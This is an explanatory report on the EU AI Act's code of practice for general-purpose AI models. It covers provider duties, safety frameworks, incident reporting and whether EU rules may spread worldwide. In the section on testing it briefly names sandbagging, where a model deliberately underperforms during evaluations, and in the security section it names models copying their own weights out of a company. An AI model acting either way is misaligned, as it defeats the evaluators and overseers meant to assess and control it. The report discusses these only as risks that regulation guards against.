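# The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI and its influence on AI governance worldwide

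## The AI Act, the code of practice and the other rules for advanced AI

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. One part of it sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, meaning the large models behind chatbots, coding agents and image generators. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is optional, but companies that don't sign must still meet those duties.

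Most other rules for advanced AI are voluntary or local. Developers have made promises, governments have agreed on principles without penalties, and a few American states have passed their own laws. The EU, a large market, has binding rules, while most of the world has non-binding ones or none. Whether the EU can set terms for the rest depends largely on legal details, starting with which models and companies the Act covers.

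### Which models and companies the Act covers

Most of the AI Act deals with uses of AI. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives examples of these such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. A model like the one behind ChatGPT fits badly into that scheme, because people can use the same model for any of these things and for thousands of harmless ones. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for the models themselves. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, a point that recurs in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law that amended the Act. The Commission does this work through its AI Office.

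In the European Commission's edition, *Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems or applications. The definition applies however the company releases the model, but it doesn't cover a model still in research or prototyping until that model reaches the market.

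"Significant generality" has no standard measure, so the European Commission's guidelines use a rule of thumb, which its *General FAQ* on the guidelines explains. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. It takes roughly that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on a large dataset. Some models above the threshold may be too narrow to qualify, while some below it may be general enough. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines.

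The Act has a stricter tier for models with systemic risk. It defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Which models count as "most advanced" changes each year. To make the definition workable, *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower mark. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model is weaker than its training suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also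 add a model below the threshold to the tier, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

The 10^25 threshold is open to doubt. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović and Soder, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank Interface, reports that the code's drafters meant its strictest rules for some 5 to 15 providers at a time, whereas about 33 models were over the threshold in mid-2025. One provider can have several models over the threshold, so the mismatch is probably smaller than it looks. But training runs have kept growing, and as of late July 2026 the Act still had the original threshold, although Article 51 requires the Commission to change it when the state of the art makes that necessary.

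A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges and wherever the company is based. The model can reach the market through a download, a cloud service, an interface that other software calls, or an app that contains it. In the Commission's reading, internal use can also count as placing a model on the market, if the process that uses it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the Union. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the computation used for the original, so this applies to very few business customers.

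These rules apply only to developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever the developers are based. A developer in California or Hangzhou that sells to Europeans has the same obligations as a European provider, and must normally also appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there.

### What the Act requires of providers

Four duties apply to every provider under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*:

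- Keep technical documentation of the model up to date, including how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act.
- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a means of spotting and respecting a rights holder's refusal to let others mine a work for data.
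- Publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and if they publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and provide the public summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

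For those models *Article 55*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, adds four more duties:

- Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, releasing it or using it.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
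- Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The article contains little else. It doesn't list risks to test for, define the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable, or set a deadline for incident reports beyond "undue delay". Prović attributes this to a common problem in regulating fast-changing technology, where precise rules are out of date before they apply and vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The EU usually addresses this by having its standardisation bodies write technical standards, but that can take years, and the duties were due to start in August 2025. The code of practice fills the gap in the meantime. Its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, turn these brief requirements into specific commitments.

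### Who wrote the code, and what it is worth in law

Under *Article 56* of the Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates codes of practice and may invite providers to help draw them up, with support from academics, civil society groups and other companies. For this code, the AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text, as the European Commission explained when the first draft came out in November 2024. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) was open for written comments until 30 March 2025. Its drafters included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), there were 13 experts by the end, and more than 1,000 participants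 had contributed. These included model providers, so companies that the code would affect helped shape it. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks.

On 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began, the Commission issued an opinion that the code covers what Articles 53 and 55 require, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, separately assessed the code and also found it adequate.

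A company that signs the code gains a recognised way to prove that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission then concentrates on whether the company follows the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signatures, a provider can withdraw at any time, or leave out a chapter and lose the benefit of signing for that part only. If the code changes, signatories decide again whether to sign the new version.

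The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign it must show by other adequate means that it meets the same duties. The Commission, which helped bring the code about, expects such a provider to explain how it does so, for instance through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the code. The code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. The Commission also warns that these companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

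Still, the code has modest formal weight, and it lost some of that in 2026. Harmonised standards have a stronger effect in EU product law because they carry a "presumption of conformity". A company that follows one is presumed to comply on the points it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. The code carries no such presumption, and companies may rely on it only until a harmonised standard appears. The Act as first adopted also let the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union" by a formal legal act, a clause still visible in the older text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. The *Digital Omnibus* removed that power. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect" and so do not need such approval. The Commission still judges whether a code is adequate, after consulting the Board.

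### When the duties apply

The Act's rules for general-purpose models take effect in stages, and the stages differ for new and old models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

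For the first year, the duties were law but the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring them. It promised to treat signatories that had not put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The 2027 deadline for models released before August 2025 probably matters less than it seems to, because developers replace their leading models every few months and few customers will still depend on ones that old.

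The *Digital Omnibus* kept these dates for general-purpose models but postponed the rules for high-risk uses because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are December 2027 for some high-risk uses and August 2028 for the rest.

### The rules elsewhere, and what an anchor would be

Outside the EU, advanced AI is governed by a mix of voluntary measures and laws. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have written their own safety frameworks, which state which severe risks they test for, what level of risk they accept and what they do when a model reaches it. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would all have such a framework. The G7 countries agreed on principles for advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. Britain, Canada, Singapore and other countries set up national institutes to study and test models.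 The British institute cannot compel developers to do anything, and the British government delayed its planned bill on frontier AI. In the United States, California and New York have passed laws for the largest developers, while the federal government's risk management framework is only guidance.

These texts are surprisingly similar in substance. Prović finds the same elements in nearly all of them: a process for managing risk, model evaluations, cybersecurity, some outside scrutiny and some sharing of information with governments. The European code is more detailed, with templates and timelines, and is backed by a law with penalties. A developer that drops a measure it promised in its own framework may face bad press, but it can also be fined if it relied on that measure to comply with Article 55.

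The EU regime could therefore work as an anchor, with voluntary or weaker rules elsewhere aligning to its binding ones. This might happen because developers prefer a single set of practices, or because legislators borrow a text that already exists. EU law might also only stop developers from abandoning promises they had made worldwide. Influence is hard to tell from coincidence. Prović, who works at the AI Office, describes the code as more a way to give legal weight to norms already emerging internationally than an attempt to export new rules. If so, a safety framework written in San Francisco that resembles the code may be one of the code's sources. Evidence that the EU regime is an anchor has to show that companies or governments did something they would not have done without the EU.

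There are three competing views of the European rules. The first is that they will become world practice, as earlier EU privacy rules did in part. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, in which companies or governments outside the EU adopt its rules without any legal obligation to do so. The effect is de facto when companies apply the rules worldwide, and de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own law. The second view is that Europe's reach will stay limited, because developers can follow one set of rules there and a weaker one elsewhere, and because other governments have their own priorities. The third is that the rules go too far and cost Europe investment and access to new models. The first two views are conflicting predictions, while the third is mainly a judgement about whether the rules are good and is compatible with either prediction. Evidence to settle the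 predictions would come from who accepted the rules, whether developers apply them outside Europe, whether other governments follow, what the Commission does to those who break them, and whether developers would rather comply than leave.

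## What the code requires of developers

A developer that signs the full code takes on twelve commitments: one on transparency, one on copyright and, for models with systemic risk, ten on safety and security. One of the drafters, Zacherl (2025), put all three chapters online in an unofficial edition, *Code of Practice*. Some rules are exact, such as deadlines in days, but many others use words like "appropriate", which leave the decision to the developer.

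### Documentation and copyright

The transparency chapter requires a signatory to have documentation ready when it places a model on the market, and to keep each version for ten years after that. The signatory can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a template with fields for the model's architecture, size, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computation and energy use. The form is fairly short; the recommended length for the description of the training process, for example, is 400 words.

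Tick boxes beside each field of the documentation form show who may see the answer: the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The AI Office can learn the number of parameters to two significant figures, while the others get only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. Companies that build on the model are not told how much computation the training took. They receive their part of the form without asking, and answers to further questions normally within 14 days. The authorities have to request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose. Developers can choose whether to publish any of the information.

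The copyright chapter requires a single written policy and several related practices. A signatory's web crawlers may not get around paywalls, and must skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. They must also obey widely used machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages that crawlers should leave alone. The developer must take "appropriate and proportionate" technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material unlawfully, and must give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain. Following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law, so it is not a defence in court. The crawling rules apply only to data that the developer collects or has others collect for it. Ordinary copyright law applies to material that third parties had already scraped.

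### The safety framework

The safety and security chapter is much longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it with its appendices. The chapter mainly requires developers to identify risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer must add protections and repeat the process. Much of this was already familiar to the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a study from Oxford, found that most measures in an earlier draft had precedents in the documents of at least five companies.

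To see how the cycle works, suppose a Californian developer that has signed the whole code plans to train a model called Tarn with 5 x 10^25 operations. That is five times the threshold for systemic risk, so the AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission. The developer does so on 1 March. At this point, nobody outside the company has any other document about Tarn.

The code then gives the developer four weeks, until 29 March, to approve a safety framework that covers Tarn. (The framework must also be in place at least two weeks before release.) The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The code fixes what the framework must contain:

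- the points during training at which the company will run quick tests;
- the risk tiers it uses, and the protections it will need at each tier;
- a forecast of when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- the people responsible for managing risk;
- whether outsiders, such as governments, have a say in decisions to go ahead.

The developer decides what to write under each of these. It might test Tarn every time the computation used so far doubles, or once a month. Its forecasts may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on other companies' estimates. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, discussed how to combine such estimates into an industry-wide view at its third meeting, according to CADE.

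At least once a year after release, the developer must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the developer has followed it, and list any breaches. The developer must also record any changes to the framework and the reasons for them.

### Identifying and testing for risks

The code specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to build or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
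- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk, though it has more freedom here. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so Tarn's developer might leave the risk to privacy off the list after concluding that much weaker models pose the same risk.

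For each risk on the list, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability and a sum in euros, or just a word such as "moderate".

The code requires testers to try to draw out everything a model can do, with at least the skill of the attackers in the risk scenario being tested. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse during tests. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because they learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every dangerous request. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

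Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is no more capable or risky than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code came out, or if the developer looked early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. Tarn is more capable than anything its developer has released, so only a failed search would exempt it. Who counts as qualified and independent is open to debate. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the question.

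Even under strict rules, test results depend on developers' judgement. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI scored the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This method risks overstating the danger, but a developer that scored refusals as failures could miss the danger and might put the same model in a lower tier. The code requires developers to report how they scored their tests but doesn't prescribe a scoring method.

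### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The code leaves the most important choice, what level of risk to accept, to the developer. For each of the four specified risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The developer must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method is adequate. The code sets no maximum probability of harm and has no list of prohibited capabilities.

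Suppose Tarn's developer has three tiers for cyber offence. In tier 1, a model helps beginners carry out well-known attacks. In tier 2, it lets a skilled attacker break into a well-defended company in days instead of months. In tier 3, it runs whole campaigns on its own. The tests put Tarn in tier 2, so the developer's framework permits release only with filters on harmful requests and full access limited to vetted security professionals. Another signatory could refuse to release any model with these abilities, and a third could release one with lighter protections. All three would have to justify their criteria to the AI Office, but none would exceed a limit in the code.

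The developer must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards. The margin must be "appropriate", but again the code gives no figure.

If the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer must not go ahead. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, then add protections and repeat the assessment. Without its filters, Tarn fails the assessment, so the developer adds them, tests again and finds the remaining risk acceptable.

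This rule covers development and use as well as release, but only for models within the Act's scope. Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the drafts, points out in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) that models used exclusively for a company's own AI research fall outside that scope. He considers this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk. The Commission's broader reading of "placing on the market" may cover some internal uses, but probably not pure research.

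### Protecting users and protecting the model

The code treats safety mitigations very differently from security mitigations. It does not make any particular safety measure compulsory, but gives examples, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. The measures a developer chooses must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, given how the developer releases the model. This matters for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can bypass a filter that runs on the developer's servers.

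The security rules are more concrete. The developer must state which attackers it intends to keep out, including outside groups about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also include insiders, among which the code counts AI models, since a model could try to copy its own weights out of the company. An appendix lists measures such as a register of every device that stores the weights, strong encryption, background checks and a review of access rights at least every six months. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

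A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing its weights. As open models improve, the exemption covers more models.

### The model report

Tarn goes on sale on 1 September. By then the AI Office must have its model report, the main document on how the developer applied its framework to this model. The report has to contain:

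- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safety and security measures and the limits of the safety measures;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months.

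The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends a shorter one with the main justification without delay. The code does not require the AI Office's approval before release, so the developer can submit the report on the morning of 1 September and release Tarn in Europe that afternoon.

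The developer must update the report when something undermines the justification it gives. If the developer makes a major change to Tarn itself, such as giving it new tools, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models, the developer must normally send an update at least every six months.

The public sees much less, because developers have to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. Papadatos presents these summaries as a firm requirement. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the condition as a serious limit on public scrutiny, and the wording supports that reading. After release, however, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the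 model, including a version with few safeguards, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Who in the company is responsible

Commitment 8 requires the developer to assign four responsibilities within its organisation: overseeing how it manages systemic risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that the work is adequate. The developer must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that the company doesn't retaliate against employees who take concerns to the authorities.

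The code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. At Tarn, a board committee would oversee the work, the heads of research and product would manage the risks, and a chief risk officer with no role in research or product would monitor them. An internal auditor would report to the board. Developers may allocate the roles differently, as "suitable" for their structure, but it is unclear how far they can depart from the model, for instance whether a company could leave the monitoring to a safety team under the head of research.

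In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study on how to interpret this commitment. It focuses on the allocation of roles because that is what most needs clarification. The study applies the usual methods of EU law: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for assigning the roles.

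The checklist doesn't amend the code, but a signatory that departs from it should probably expect questions. The checklist came out more than 15 months after the code and nearly three months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so signatories had to set up these roles before they had this guidance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the taskforce does similar work on other parts of the code to make its application consistent.

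### Reporting a serious incident

In November, criminals use Tarn to break into the network of an electricity company and copy its customer records. The developer must send the AI Office a first report, and national authorities too where applicable. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
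| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Tarn's developer has five days to report the intrusion, starting when it becomes aware that its model was involved. It would have had two days if the intruders had also irreversibly damaged the grid. A reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough to trigger the duty.

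The first report covers the harm, the chain of events, and what the developer has done or plans to do in response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code does not require the developer to tell the public about the incident.

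The break-in may also undermine the reasons for accepting Tarn's cyber risk. If so, the developer has to update the model report and might have to tighten the filters or withdraw the model.

The strict reporting deadlines apply only once the developer learns of an incident, so a company that looks less hard will have fewer incidents to report. The code requires "appropriate" monitoring and lists possible methods, from user feedback to searches of public forums, but doesn't make any single one compulsory. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the taskforce discussed how information on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment.

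### Does it matter that developers set their own limits?

Critics see the developer's freedom to decide what risk is acceptable as the code's main weakness. In aviation, by contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents at less than one per billion flight hours, according to AI Frontiers, and manufacturers can't choose a higher one. An AI developer sets its own limit while competing to release first, and the people who might suffer from a lax limit have no say in it.

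The freedom also makes it hard to compare companies. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the research organisation GovAI in October 2026, examined one of the four specified risks and found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Most evaluations cover ordinary public use, while programmes that give trusted customers fuller access receive less consistent attention. The AI Office could therefore compare two model reports and be unable to tell which model is more dangerous.

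A limit set in advance still partly constrains the company that set it. CSET argues that developers can't adjust their tolerance flexibly just before a release, when the pressure to go ahead is greatest, but the code lets a developer update its framework and doesn't expressly forbid it from moving a tier. The developer would have to explain the change in writing and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. A looser framework might also fail the requirement to be at least "state of the art", a standard that rises as the field's methods improve. This gives the AI Office an argument against companies that fall behind.

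Defenders also argue that fixed thresholds would soon be outdated. In July 2025 the chapter's drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would, within a few years, exceed the Act's own threshold of 10^25 operations. A test score written into the code could become outdated just as quickly. The Commission's research centre, the JRC, says safety benchmarks for the specified risks are still in development. Even Martino Lena, who criticises the discretion developers have, thinks fixed safety standards may be the wrong target for regulators.

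This is a good argument against fixed limits on capabilities or test scores, but a weaker one against a limit on harm. A limit of one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours means the same for a new aircraft as for an old one. Such a limit is harder to apply to AI because regulators can count crashes and flight hours, but nobody can yet estimate with similar confidence how much a given model raises the chance of a biological attack. A maximum probability in the code would look stricter than it was, because developers would still produce the estimates that decide whether they meet it.

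Some proposals would reduce developers' discretion without setting a common limit. GovAI recommends linking each capability threshold to a named response and reporting biological risk in a standard format. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make value judgements, so that outsiders can see and challenge them. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. For now, the code is better at holding a developer to its own limit than at ensuring that the limit is good, and a bad limit will stand unless the AI Office is willing to reject the justification for it.

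### Measures on the model and measures on paper

Some of the code's measures require developers to train a model differently, test it, protect it or withhold it from release. Developers can meet others by writing documents or reorganising their staff.

| Part of the code | Work on the model | Documents and organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | None | Model documentation |
| Copyright | Crawling rules, safeguards against copied outputs | Copyright policy, terms of use, complaints |
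| Safety framework | Quick tests during training | The framework, forecasts, yearly assessment |
| Identifying and analysing risk | Internal and external evaluations | Scenarios, risk estimates |
| Accepting risk | Holding back, restricting or withdrawing the model | Tiers and their justification |
| Mitigations | Data filtering, refusal training, output filters, protection of the weights | Statement of which attackers to keep out |
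| Reports, roles and incidents | None directly | Model report, allocation of roles, incident reports, public summaries |

Evaluations are a borderline case because they involve work on the model but change it only if the developer acts on the results. Documents can also have indirect effects, since a company that must justify a release in writing may test more carefully.

Some of the work a developer does to comply with the code may not affect users outside Europe. If Tarn's developer leaves a newspaper's archive out of the training data because the publisher opted out, the model that Brazilians use is trained without it too. Protecting the weights from theft also benefits people everywhere. But the developer could switch on an output filter for European users alone, and the model report needs to go only to the AI Office.

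## The view that European rules will become world practice

People who expect European rules to spread mostly rely on a theory by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU can export its standards without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) describes how. Few global companies can afford to lose the European market, so they adapt their products to its rules. Many then follow the same rules elsewhere because running separate systems would cost more. Companies that already comply may also lobby their own governments to adopt similar rules.

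European politicians wanted EU rules on AI to become world practice well before the AI Act existed. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, soon to be Commission President, and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, called for an AI version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the most detailed attempt to apply Bradford's theory to AI, opens with these calls. When the code of practice came out, Chatham House expected it to be valuable for global governance (*The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025).

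### Data protection as the model case

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over their personal data, such as having a company erase it or moving it to another service. It covers any organisation anywhere that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. It also requires companies to consider data protection while they develop a product, which is known as "privacy by design". Bradford argues that this leads them to design to a single standard, which the EU sets because it is the strictest regulator. A company that has rebuilt its databases so that it can find and delete one person's records has little reason to build another set without that function.

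Some evidence suggests that the GDPR did influence practice outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to erasure and the right to move their data. Some of those sites may have been preparing for California's own privacy law, which took effect in 2020. Six countries, including Japan, Argentina and New Zealand, had also adopted rules similar to the GDPR. ITIF, an American think tank that opposes the spread of European rules, accepts that the privacy rules spread widely. Its report *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found strong signs of their influence outside Europe, as governments tried to keep their access to the EU market.

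European privacy law is an imperfect precedent for the AI Act, however. Some scholars trace the earlier spread of European privacy norms to a treaty that predates the EU's first data protection law and came from the Council of Europe, a separate body. The GDPR also gives governments a direct reason to copy it, because personal data can flow freely from the EU only to countries whose protection the Commission considers adequate. Passing a law similar to the AI Act does not give a country's AI companies easier access to Europe, so any effect on AI has to depend more on what companies decide is in their own interest.

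### Bradford's conditions applied to general-purpose AI

Bradford names five conditions, all of which must hold: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, a target that can't escape them, and a product that is hard to divide into regional versions.

The EU has about 450 million consumers, and Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the world AI market at at least 15%, based on several rough estimates. For example, Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion that the world spent on AI in 2021, and the EU's share of the world economy was 15%. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they are a weak guide to today's market for general-purpose models. Companies will stay in Europe if their sales there are large in absolute terms. If those sales are also a large share of their total, they are more likely to apply European rules elsewhere, because a separate version for the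 rest of the world would earn less. A share of 15 to 20% is probably enough to keep most companies in Europe, but it leaves at least four-fifths of their sales elsewhere.

Siegmann and Anderljung add that for EU rules to spread, the same companies must sell both in Europe and outside it. EU rules on chemicals spread because the chemical industry is global, while rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell within one region. General-purpose AI is much more like chemicals, since a few developers sell the same models nearly everywhere. When a market has few sellers, it is also easier for them all to adopt the same approach. Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide, although it was voluntary, like the AI code.

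Regulatory capacity means being able to write workable rules and to punish companies that break them. The code's expert drafters and its long consultation with developers help the EU write workable rules. The AI Office's ability to punish violations is less certain, and Prović and Soder say the code's success will ultimately depend on it. If developers can ignore the rules in Europe without consequences, they have no compliance practices to extend to other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung also expect the EU to benefit from regulating first, because developers that have already paid to meet European rules are more likely to keep following them, and other governments have a reason to make later laws compatible.

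The European rules are stricter than most others mainly because they are binding. Where the code matches what leading developers already did voluntarily, the EU could at most stop them from doing less. And since developers set their own risk limits, there is no European limit that could be adopted worldwide. The procedure for setting and defending limits is the main thing that can spread.

Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rules must be inelastic, meaning that regulation doesn't drive it away. Investors can move their money to another country, but consumers rarely move to escape a rule. The condition mostly holds for general-purpose AI, because a developer can't avoid the Act by moving its laboratory. It could still delay a European launch or give up the market, though that may not be realistic. Customers outside Europe can avoid the rules more easily. If the European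 rules made a model worse, a Brazilian company could switch to a rival that doesn't sell in Europe.

### When one version is cheaper than two

According to Bradford, the last condition, non-divisibility, is the most important in the theory because it explains why companies follow one set of rules worldwide in some cases but not in others. The obstacle to division can be legal: a merger of two global companies can't go ahead in America alone if the EU forbids it. It can also be technical, if a company can't separate its services by region, or economic, if separation is possible but too expensive. Some companies could separate their products cheaply but don't want customers to learn that Europeans get better protection.

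Siegmann and Anderljung turn the economic part into a rule. A company that has decided to stay in Europe compares its profits elsewhere under two strategies: selling the European version there too, or making another one. Applying the European rules worldwide is more profitable if

**lost sales + extra running costs < duplication costs + fixed costs of meeting other countries' rules**

The left side is what the company loses by using the European version outside Europe. Some customers may like it less, and some measures cost money for every additional user. The right side is what the company saves by not having to develop a second version, maintain it and make it comply with other countries' rules. The cost of setting up European compliance is on neither side, because the company pays it in both cases. The rule assumes that a product that complies with EU law also complies with the law everywhere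 else.

The cost of making a separate version for the EU depends on how early in development it has to split from the version used elsewhere, a split Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. Developers collect data, train a model on it, adjust the model's behaviour, test it and build an interface around it. If the training data has to differ, developers must do every later step twice, whereas changing only the interface costs little. When Europe revised its rules on driver assistance, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot there and left cars in other countries unchanged.

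Iradukunda, writing in 2025 for the ILINA Program, a Kenyan AI safety research programme, applies similar reasoning to the code. The code's safety measures act on the model, so making a separate version for each market would cost a developer more than applying the measures everywhere. The argument is most convincing for measures that affect training or the security of the weights. A developer that protects its European servers gains little if thieves can copy the same weights from a server in Texas. The argument is weaker for measures that a developer adds around a finished model.

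Tarn, the invented model from the previous section, can illustrate both cases. Suppose it earns €2 billion a year in Europe and €8 billion elsewhere, and its Californian developer is considering two measures. The first is to remove material on biological weapons from the training data. The second is to screen requests for help with cyberattacks using a filter, with human reviewers checking doubtful cases. All figures are hypothetical, and lost sales count in full as lost profit.

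| Yearly cost | Filtering the training data | Filtering requests |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales outside Europe | €40 million | €80 million |
| Extra running costs outside Europe | €0 | €80 million |
| **European measure worldwide** | **€40 million** | **€160 million** |
| Second training run | €400 million | €0 |
| Separate testing, upkeep and sorting of customers | €80 million | €20 million |
| **Second version** | **€480 million** | **€20 million** |

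A developer that filters its training data to meet European rules would clearly do best to sell the same model worldwide. A few biologists outside Europe may switch to a competitor, but a second training run would cost far more than the developer would lose in sales to them. It would train a second, unfiltered model only if the filtered one lost it more than 6% of its sales outside Europe.

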